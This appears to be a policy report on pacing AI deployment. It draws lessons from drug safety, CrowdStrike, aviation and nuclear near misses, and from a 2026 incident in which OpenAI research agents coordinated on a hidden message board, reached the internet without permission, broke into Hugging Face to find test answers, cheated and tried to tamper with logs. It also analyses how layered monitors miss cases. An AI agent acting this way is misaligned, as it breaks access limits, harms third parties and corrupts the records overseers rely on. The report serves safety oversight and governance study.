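Suppose that universal use brings a benefit of 1 per period but causes damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and that society values the next period at 90% of this one. Without learning, society should adopt the technology only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. At 27%, one period of universal use has an expected loss of 0.08, but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. The 73% chance that it is safe and society can keep using it next period is worth 0.66 today. Universal use is therefore worthwhile, as long as society can stop if the technology proves harmful.

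If early adoption is permanent, the best first step in this example is only about 45% adoption. When the chance of harm is 20%, the best first step is about 69% adoption, whereas a society that could not learn more would adopt the technology fully at once. Gans compares learning from use with learning in a laboratory, which needs no adoption. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best pace. Optimists are people who would adopt the technology even if they could learn nothing more, and pessimists are those who would not.

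| | Society can reverse adoption | Society cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| Learning in a laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

Gans finds some value in a first release even if it cannot be reversed, because it can inform the decision about everyone else. Guerreiro and colleagues leave out this benefit because they treat an irreversible release as a single decision. Gans's analysis seems closer to an AI release in which the first users keep the model but the company can still refuse access to others.

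Gans's argument for speed applies only to harms that society can survive and then stop. It does not justify releasing a system to the public to discover what a company could learn from its own tests. Staged deployment is most useful for finding harms that depend on how large numbers of people behave, such as any harm to education when most students have the same assistant.

A regulator that limits early use must also decide when to raise the limit. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that an adaptive limit gives the best worst-case outcome when the regulator does not know what companies have learned. The limit should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change, so a company's assurance that all is well would not be enough without convincing evidence.

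### Drug safety after approval

Even the largest trials before a drug's approval are small compared with the number of people who eventually take it. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Even with 1,000 patients taking the drug, a trial has a 37% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. A six-month trial will also miss any side effect that takes a year to develop.

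*Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes a 2017 *JAMA* study in which Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. New safety problems led to official action on 32% of the products, and the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years. There were 123 actions: 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The usual correction therefore changed how doctors used the product without removing it from the market.

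*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs that had reached patients early. The FDA later took safety action on 69% of them, after a median of 2.2 years. The study also counted milder warnings, so the 69% is not directly comparable with Downing's 32%.

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, shows how a fairly common harm can stay hidden. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. In a later trial, 46 of the 1,287 people taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of the 1,299 taking a placebo. The difference became clear only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about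 80 million people had taken it.

In that trial, Vioxx caused about one extra event for every 64 patients. If doctors could have recognised which events the drug caused, about 190 patients would probably have been enough to find one, by the rule of three. But heart attacks are common among older people, and doctors could not tell what had caused any individual case, so researchers needed a comparison group and enough time.

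AI may cause harms that no single case would prove, such as slightly weakening students' writing or making fraud slightly more common. A company could detect such effects by choosing its first users at random from a waiting list and comparing them with people still waiting. Choosing the most trusted applicants instead would make that comparison much less reliable, and opening the model to everyone would remove the comparison group.

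### A software update that skipped the stages

A software company often releases an update first to a few machines, called canaries. If these keep working, the company sends the update to larger and larger groups, called rings. It waits after each step and checks the data that the machines send back. If crashes rise, it stops the release and restores the previous version.

CrowdStrike, a security company, already used staged releases for new versions of the program that protects its customers' computers. Its staff installed each version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company did not stage the smaller updates that specify which new attacks the program should look for. It treated these as data instead of code and sent them quickly because threats change quickly.

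On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent an update to computers running Windows. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), an automatic checker had wrongly approved the update, which made the computers crash. CrowdStrike reversed it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft figure reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted organisations including hospitals and airlines.

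Withdrawing CrowdStrike's update protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those already stuck restarting. It took ten days for about 99% of the company's Windows installations to come back online. Because repair was much slower than withdrawal, the number of machines in the first group to receive the update mattered more than how quickly it was withdrawn.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that made the program read a 21st input when it had received only 20. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because none of them used the 21st input, but the company had taken their success as evidence that the next one would be safe.

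The faulty CrowdStrike update was close to an ideal case for staged deployment, because the harm was common, immediate and easy to see. Installing the update on a few dozen varied machines first would almost certainly have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike now releases these updates to a small group of machines first, then to further groups after waiting periods, and lets customers decide where and when to install them. Waiting leaves some machines unprotected against new attacks for longer, but even a short first stage would have prevented most of the damage.

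AI companies also change their products without releasing a new model, for instance by adding a tool, rewriting the model's standing instructions or adjusting a filter. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggested reassessing the risks when a model gains access to tools. CrowdStrike's experience suggests releasing these changes in stages too, including urgent repairs to safeguards.

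### Published weights, short-lived models and competitors

Staged deployment depends on being able to withdraw the model, which is impossible once its weights are public. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its servers before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the first release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper notes that serious research into social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, the period when the model runs only on its servers is the last chance to observe it in use and still withdraw it, and weak security can shorten that period.

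A frontier model may also have a successor before its slow harms appear. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after that. If a harm takes six months to become visible, many users will have moved to a later model by then. The company could keep monitoring the first group of users after moving them to the new model, which would at least show the effects of using the series.

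Competitors can make a staged release less useful. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival that releases everything at once. If the company spends six months on its first stages, the public gets a similar model from the rival after three months. From then on, the company's caution still prevents harm from its own model, but it no longer delays the public's exposure to the capability. In the GPT-2 case, OpenAI concluded that keeping a model secret was not a lasting strategy once others could reproduce it.

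The company could publish what it learned from its first users, including which safeguards failed, so that the rival could fix similar weaknesses before its own release. A legal limit on early use, as in the policy of Guerreiro and colleagues, would also stop the rival from skipping the first stage if both companies were under the same regulator. The limit would be less effective against a foreign company that published its model's weights.

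## Monitoring inside the laboratory and incident reporting

A model runs in training, in tests and on employees' computers long before it has customers. Outsiders can rarely see what it does there. Employees can read only a tiny part of its activity, so they depend on programs that flag suspicious behaviour, someone who recognises what it means, and a quick way for that person to reach someone who can stop the work. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, staff and security tools noticed trouble several times over nearly eight weeks before anyone understood what was happening.

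### From an alert to a stop

Companies monitor both their computers and their AI models. Security monitoring raises an alert when, for example, an account gains unusual permissions or one computer connects to another for no apparent reason. Chain-of-thought monitors, which are usually AI models, check a model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI's technical report on the 2026 incident lists what the company's monitors look for, including deception, cheating, sabotage, copying data out and getting round safeguards.

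Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed a typical monitoring arrangement from public documents. One program flags suspicious sessions, others filter and summarise them, and people read a small share in depth.

Monitoring uses layers to reduce the number of alerts people must read. Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones produces about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. Reading a day's alerts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours. If a second filter clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, 58 alerts remain, about eight of them real, and one person can read them in about five hours. But the two layers miss about two of the ten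 dangerous sessions, while the first monitor alone misses one.

Monitoring can also start too late. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing agent sessions after they end. If an agent does something dangerous in the first hour of a ten-hour session, even an instant review at the end comes at least nine hours after the action.

Since the incident, OpenAI has aimed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

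The second half-hour is the more important change because it makes stopping the default. A tired engineer working at night now needs a good reason to continue an expensive run, rather than a good reason to halt it. This works only if managers accept that some of the stopped runs will have been harmless.

An hour from alert to pause is much shorter than the months that outside reviews take, but AI agents also work quickly. During the 2026 incident, agents shared another company's passwords and keys with one another 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers, before OpenAI's first half-hour would have ended.

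### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models were supposed to work separately, many of them without internet access. On 12 May, one agent left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a file it needed. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

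OpenAI had four chances to notice.

| Date | What staff or security tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Work continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
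| 5 July | The shared service had broken down, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

Between the third and fourth of these dates, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for answers to the hacking test, ExploitGym. From 11 to 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

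The agents took less than three days to go from finding usable Hugging Face passwords to copying the company's internal code. OpenAI took about 54 days to go from the first observation in late May to the alert that led it to discover what had happened. Responders began stopping the tests within five hours and 34 minutes of that alert, less than half a percent of the total delay. This response was reasonably fast, although OpenAI did not stop all work with the main model involved until 25 July.

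Where Rosenbacke and colleagues refer to a July audit, OpenAI's own report describes the alert of 19 July and a day of investigation.

### Why the early signals did not help

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July breakdown did not know about the message board or the importance of the agents' messages to one another. Another team had seen the board six weeks earlier, and on-call staff had linked it to the hacking test eight days earlier. Neither observation had reached a decision-maker in a usable form, so the measurement lag had not ended.

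Each group also had a plausible local explanation. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so scanning during one could look normal. A broken service looked like a security and maintenance problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* admits that the company at first understood even the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later saw that the cause was models resorting to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks.

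That misunderstanding shaped the repair. On 5 and 6 July, responders closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. They did not change the models, some of which had been in training while the board and the internet were available. On 8 July, the day after tests resumed, agents reached the internet again and started a new board, because the repair had not addressed the source of the problem.

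Chain-of-thought monitoring might have helped, but OpenAI had focused it on employees' use of coding agents and much less on research. OpenAI says its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about the next incident, because investigators improved their search methods after learning what had happened in this one. That warning would also have come about six weeks after one that a human team had already received.

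When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often as one training run progressed. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply. Tracking either rate during training could have alerted OpenAI to the problem before the hacking tests began.

Another clue was that the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have predicted that persistent agents would look for other ways to finish such tasks, and either removed the tasks or given the agents an acceptable way to give up. This would have been feedforward, and much less work than catching the agents afterwards.

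### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from any removals noted in the report.

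Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, partly by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI found no case in which the tampering altered the records that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. Successful tampering would have made the monitoring itself unreliable.

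Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that covers the attack but none of the four dates in the table. The independent report is therefore strong on what the agents did, but the public depends on OpenAI to explain why its staff did not stop them sooner. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response and says it is still reviewing its procedures.

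METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR suggests that narrower initial investigations could make basic facts public sooner. That seems a sensible compromise between speed and depth, as long as the longer investigation follows.

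The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions that coincided at OpenAI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel thinks the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more deeply worried that agents may learn to understand safeguards and plan around them.

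Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with models. The objection is somewhat overstated, since the panel did criticise OpenAI's security, but it fits the delay well. Better-behaved models would have prevented the incident, but the weeks between the first sighting and the stop resulted from how people at one company passed on information and made decisions.

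### Looking back through the records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. If each incident appears in one transcript, a team that reads a random 1% of the transcripts has only a 4% chance of seeing any of the four. Such a search therefore has to be largely automatic. The fourth incident was added later, which suggests that even a deliberate search can miss cases. The search also requires complete records, because a company that deletes its transcripts after a month cannot search them for a danger it discovers later.

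Through the review, one company learned from another's accident what to look for, though this feedback was slow. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Meta also admitted that its AI systems had misbehaved in a similar way. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The company also plans to track model misalignment regularly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

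A jump in disclosed incidents after a scandal is weak evidence that models are getting worse, because companies have also started looking harder. For outsiders to tell whether models got worse or companies just searched more, companies would have to publish how many sessions they searched and how thoroughly, along with the number of incidents.

### A hazard analysis of a generic laboratory

Carlucci and colleagues published their study in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's incident became public. They wanted to know whether methods from aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry could find dangers that tests of a model would miss. Their subject was an imaginary but typical AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They applied three methods:

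- System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) reads the documents that describe how an organisation is meant to work, and looks for missing controllers, duties and feedback.
- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who controls what, then asks how each control action could cause harm, for instance by coming too late.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) asks how ordinary variations in everyday work could combine to cause harm even if nothing fails.

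STECA found that published safety frameworks describe technical safeguards in some detail but are much vaguer about who is in charge. Four control actions had no named owner: maintaining the rules on access, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting the AI system. The documents named someone who could temporarily widen deployment before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it.

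If one manager can approve wider use of an AI system in an afternoon, but restricting it requires a meeting of people nobody has identified, deployment will tend to widen even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

STPA showed that a correct decision to shut an agent down could still fail if the signal got lost or waited in a queue before reaching the person in charge, or if the procedure for deciding took too long. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a monitor with a 30-minute delay is fast enough for an agent that can change code in seconds. Because the monitor often reviews finished sessions, its warning may also arrive after the company has added the agent's code to its systems.

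FRAM's most important finding was that safeguards can weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to access rules and forget to withdraw them. They delete alerts that have never caught anything. The number of code changes grows while the number of human reviewers stays the same. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them result from the same pressure to work faster, so they all reduce safety.

Suppose a dangerous change has to get past four independent safeguards, each of which misses 10% of such changes, so that one in 10,000 gets through. If each safeguard weakens until it misses 20%, 16 in 10,000 get through. A manager who looked at only one safeguard would see its misses double, while the overall risk had risen sixteenfold. The safeguards are probably not fully independent, since in the study's model the same group sets the rules for all of them.

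The method also identified a sudden version of the problem. When a company replaces the model behind its agents, their behavior changes overnight, but the monitors are still tuned to the old model. Two further problems concern reviewers' independence. Code written by agents gradually becomes the standard reviewers use to judge new code. And a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the two match instead of working out what the code does.

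The study used only public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have owners for all four control actions without having published their names. They did not observe how people work, which FRAM normally requires, and they did not rank the dangers by likelihood. FRAM also assumes that everyone in the system is trying to do the job properly, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The results are best read as a list of things to check inside a real company.

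In OpenAI's incident, one team had a signal that never reached the people in charge, which is one of the failures the study described. In its plan to prevent a repeat, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their return to use. This suggests that in at least one company, the gap was not only in the published documents.

### Confidential reports from pilots

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Suppose five companies each have a certain kind of near miss once every two years, and recognising the pattern takes three cases. A company on its own would need six years on average, but if all five shared their cases, they would need a little over 14 months.

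American aviation learned from a crash that airlines need to share reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

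The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.

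People who report also get limited immunity, which encourages them to be honest about mistakes. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

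The system has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. Experienced pilots and controllers screen them and send out alerts about urgent hazards, such as a confusing chart or a badly lit runway. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

It is harder to show how many accidents the reporting system has prevented. Flying on American airlines has become far safer since 1976, but cockpit warning systems, better engines and better training all contributed. The number of reports does not measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and pilots, for example, report more when they think someone may have caught them. The best evidence comes from individual hazards that one person reported and another then fixed. These cases make it likely that the system helps, but they cannot be used to estimate by how much.

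For AI, the most useful feature to copy is probably the separation between the body that receives reports and the one that punishes. An engineer who wrongly advised against stopping a test has a strong reason to keep quiet, and so does the company. Confidentiality would be harder to achieve than in aviation, because hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess where a report came from. The system would also need to protect companies' commercial secrets. Legal duties to report serious incidents would have to work alongside it without discouraging people from using it.

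### The warning before Three Mile Island

A good reporting system can still fail if nobody acts on what it collects. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. A misleading instrument reading made the operators think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they realised the valve was open and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its core was unharmed.

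Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, understood the danger. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly proposed sending clearer instructions to every plant with a similar reactor. In February 1978 Bert Dunn warned in a memo that the same mistake at higher power could have damaged the core. Another department raised a technical question about the proposed instructions, and the matter was still unresolved a year later.

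On 28 March 1979, a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators had received no new instructions and made the same mistake. This reactor was at 97% power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak. About half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised both the industry and its regulator for failing to learn from earlier events.

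OpenAI's staff saw the early signs but did not understand what they meant. In the Davis-Besse case, two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood the problem and wrote it down, but 18 months later their finding had still not reached the plant operators. An AI company that installs better monitors could therefore still fail to get warnings to the people who need to act on them. Setting a deadline for answering each warning, and naming a person who must either act or explain in writing why not, would address this more directly.

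After the accident, the nuclear industry set up an institute to share lessons between plants. The regulator began to study accident precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. Its analysts estimate the probability that each event would have led to core damage. They count an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

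Adding up the probabilities turns near misses into a rough measure of risk:

expected accidents = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Twenty events that each had a 1% chance of leading to an accident add up to 0.2 expected accidents. If they happened over five years, the industry's expected rate was about one accident every 25 years, even though none had occurred. By tracking this rate, a regulator can see whether risk is rising or falling without waiting for a disaster.

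The calculation relies on a detailed model of how a reactor can fail, and AI has nothing comparable. Carlucci and colleagues rejected a numerical approach because there is no established way to break a loss of control into steps with known probabilities, and no catastrophic case from which to estimate them. For now, investigators could at least record which safeguards failed in each incident, which held, and how many were left. If incidents at several companies increasingly got past all but the last safeguard, that would be a warning even without exact probabilities.

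### Low injury rates at Texas City

Companies can also carefully monitor the wrong thing for years. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. The level gauge could not measure that high and showed the liquid slowly falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed through a vent and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited near trailers full of contractors.

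The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had recorded its lowest ever injury rate in 2004, well below the industry average, even though three workers died there in major accidents that year. An injury rate mostly reflects frequent, minor accidents, such as falls and cuts. These have different causes from explosions, so a campaign to get workers to hold handrails can improve the rate while pipes corrode and alarms go unrepaired. A separate panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

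More relevant signals were available. The same vent system had released flammable vapour in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and liquid had risen too high in the tower during most recent restarts. Because nothing terrible had happened, staff came to treat high levels as normal. The industry later adopted indicators that count leaks, including small ones, and how often a plant has to use its safety equipment.

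An AI company could make BP's mistake by judging its safety from what customers experience. In OpenAI's incident, agents in the research environment broke into another company, but this did not affect the data of OpenAI's customers or how its products worked. In a test OpenAI ran afterwards, the instructions and software it supplies with ChatGPT made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same kind of task. Statistics from the product would therefore have looked excellent during the break-in.

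Carlucci and colleagues suggest measurements closer to the ones refineries adopted, including the share of activity that is monitored, the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to access rules, and the amount of agent-written code per human reviewer. Some of these figures would help an attacker, so they propose publishing totals and giving the details to an auditor in confidence. All of these measurements can be taken before anyone is harmed, and most would show a deteriorating safeguard while the company could still repair it easily.

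## Slowing, pausing and reversing development

When a warning reaches someone with the authority to act, they can do anything from restricting a few customers' access to stopping all training. The mildest responses are quick and easy to undo, but they leave most of the company's work running.

| Action | How fast it acts | What it leaves running | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting use | Minutes to days | Training, research and all permitted uses | Easily |
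| Delaying release | At once | Training and internal use | Easily, though it loses sales |
| Delaying internal use | At once | Training, and research with older models | Easily |
| Moving compute or staff to safety work | Days for compute, weeks or months for staff | Capability research with what remains | Quickly for compute, more slowly for staff |
| Capping training | Only when a run would exceed the cap | Research, and all training below the cap | Yes, but capability may then jump |
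| Halting training | Hours for one run, longer for a whole company | Finished models and usually research | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Withdrawing a model | Minutes, if it runs only on the company's servers | All other models, and any copies people have downloaded | Yes, by restoring access |

Even if a company deletes a model's weights, its staff can train a similar model again, probably faster than the first time.

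A partial cut in compute also slows research less than the size of the cut suggests. In the simple model behind Cotra's estimate, where labour and compute matter equally, halving research compute slows research only to 71% of its former speed. For the example company in the earlier calculations, the doubling time would rise from 4 months to 5.7, and the overshoot during a five-month lag would fall from 2.4 times to 1.8 times.

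### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI halted work on its newest models twice in 2026. The first halt followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

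On 7 August, during this halt, OpenAI also said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI defines this level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so the slowdown mainly affected capability research.

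Some of the new safeguards slow research even when nothing is paused. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the model use it covers. With a fixed amount of compute, the company can therefore run only about 83% as much of that use.

The second halt came on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. The halt covered training, evaluation and any use of the latest models with tools, while ChatGPT and the public API kept running.

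In another incident, on 20 September, an agent in a test used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff stepped in three minutes later. The equivalent delay in the summer had been about 54 days. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run involved and to begin a new one with more alignment training. Of the responses in 2026, this came closest to a reversal, because the company gave up a partly trained model instead of only postponing it.

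OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition includes no test that the safeguards must pass, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had met it.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic slowed down in two steps. In the summer it paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Amodei announced the larger step on 30 November, saying the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January.

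The training delay was only part of it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists three other measures:

- Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved.
- It had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
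- It had limited the internal use of one frontier model until it could do more tests.

Smaller-scale research and sales of every model already on the market continued. Amodei said the research would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The company will extend the delay if its progress on security and alignment is not good enough by January.

Lotz reports that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. METR needs roughly two weeks to estimate a time horizon, so the wait allows one round of tests, but it is much too short for an outside review like METR's review of the August risk report.

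Outsiders cannot easily check how much of this is a real sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a sham pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. The staff transfers make a sham less likely, since they are disruptive and many employees can see them.

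### A delay of two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulated the effect of the training delay. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The model represents AI development as a loop. Researchers and AI systems use compute to run experiments and find better training methods. These methods produce more capable AI, which speeds up the research. The estimate's main assumption is that research continues while pretraining waits. When the training run starts in January, it can use six more weeks of discoveries, so it produces a better model than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. The main loss is that researchers go without the new model's help for six weeks.

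If a 42-day delay sets progress back by only two or three days in the end, about 93% to 95% of normal progress continues during the delay. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "far from all". The two may be measuring different things, since Amodei was probably thinking of the next model and Lifland of milestones several models later. Lifland's estimate also covers only the pretraining delay and is based on other work continuing. Moving more than 100 people away from capability research slows that work, so Anthropic's measures together probably delay progress by more than three days.

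The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model, provided that it applies to every new model from now on.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait, which Amodei wants in legislation, are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A repeated two-week wait can achieve more than a single six-week delay because it interrupts the amplifying loop. Each new model starts speeding up research two weeks later, and the effect builds up over successive models.

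### How overhang builds up

Most ways of slowing AI restrict one part of development while the rest continues. The progress that accumulates in the unrestricted parts is called the overhang.

Suppose that a company's models double in capability every four months, and that a limit holds them at a level of 100 for six months. Researchers keep finding better methods at half the usual rate, about the share that Ivanov estimated would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. Six months at half speed is worth three months of normal progress. When the limit ends, the company can train a model at

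100 × 2^(3/4) = 168

Capability rises by two-thirds in one step. It then grows at the old rate, three months behind where it would have been without the six-month limit.

The next table shows how the result depends on the share of progress that continues unobserved. The figures exclude the time needed to train the new model and assume that danger begins at a level of 400, which the company would have reached in eight months without a limit.

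| Progress that continues | Jump when the limit ends | Lasting delay | Time from the end of the limit to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 months | 8 months |
| Half | 1.7 times | 3 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 2.5 times | 18 days | 2.6 months |
| All | 2.8 times | None | 2 months |

If some AI progress continues during a pause, a company that restarts development needs a larger safety buffer than before, because its first new model may pass both the tripwire and the danger level at once.

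### Four kinds of limit

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that nearly every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang. The proposals differ in what accumulates.

| Limit | What continues | What accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning and research on all methods | Better pretraining methods that nobody has used |
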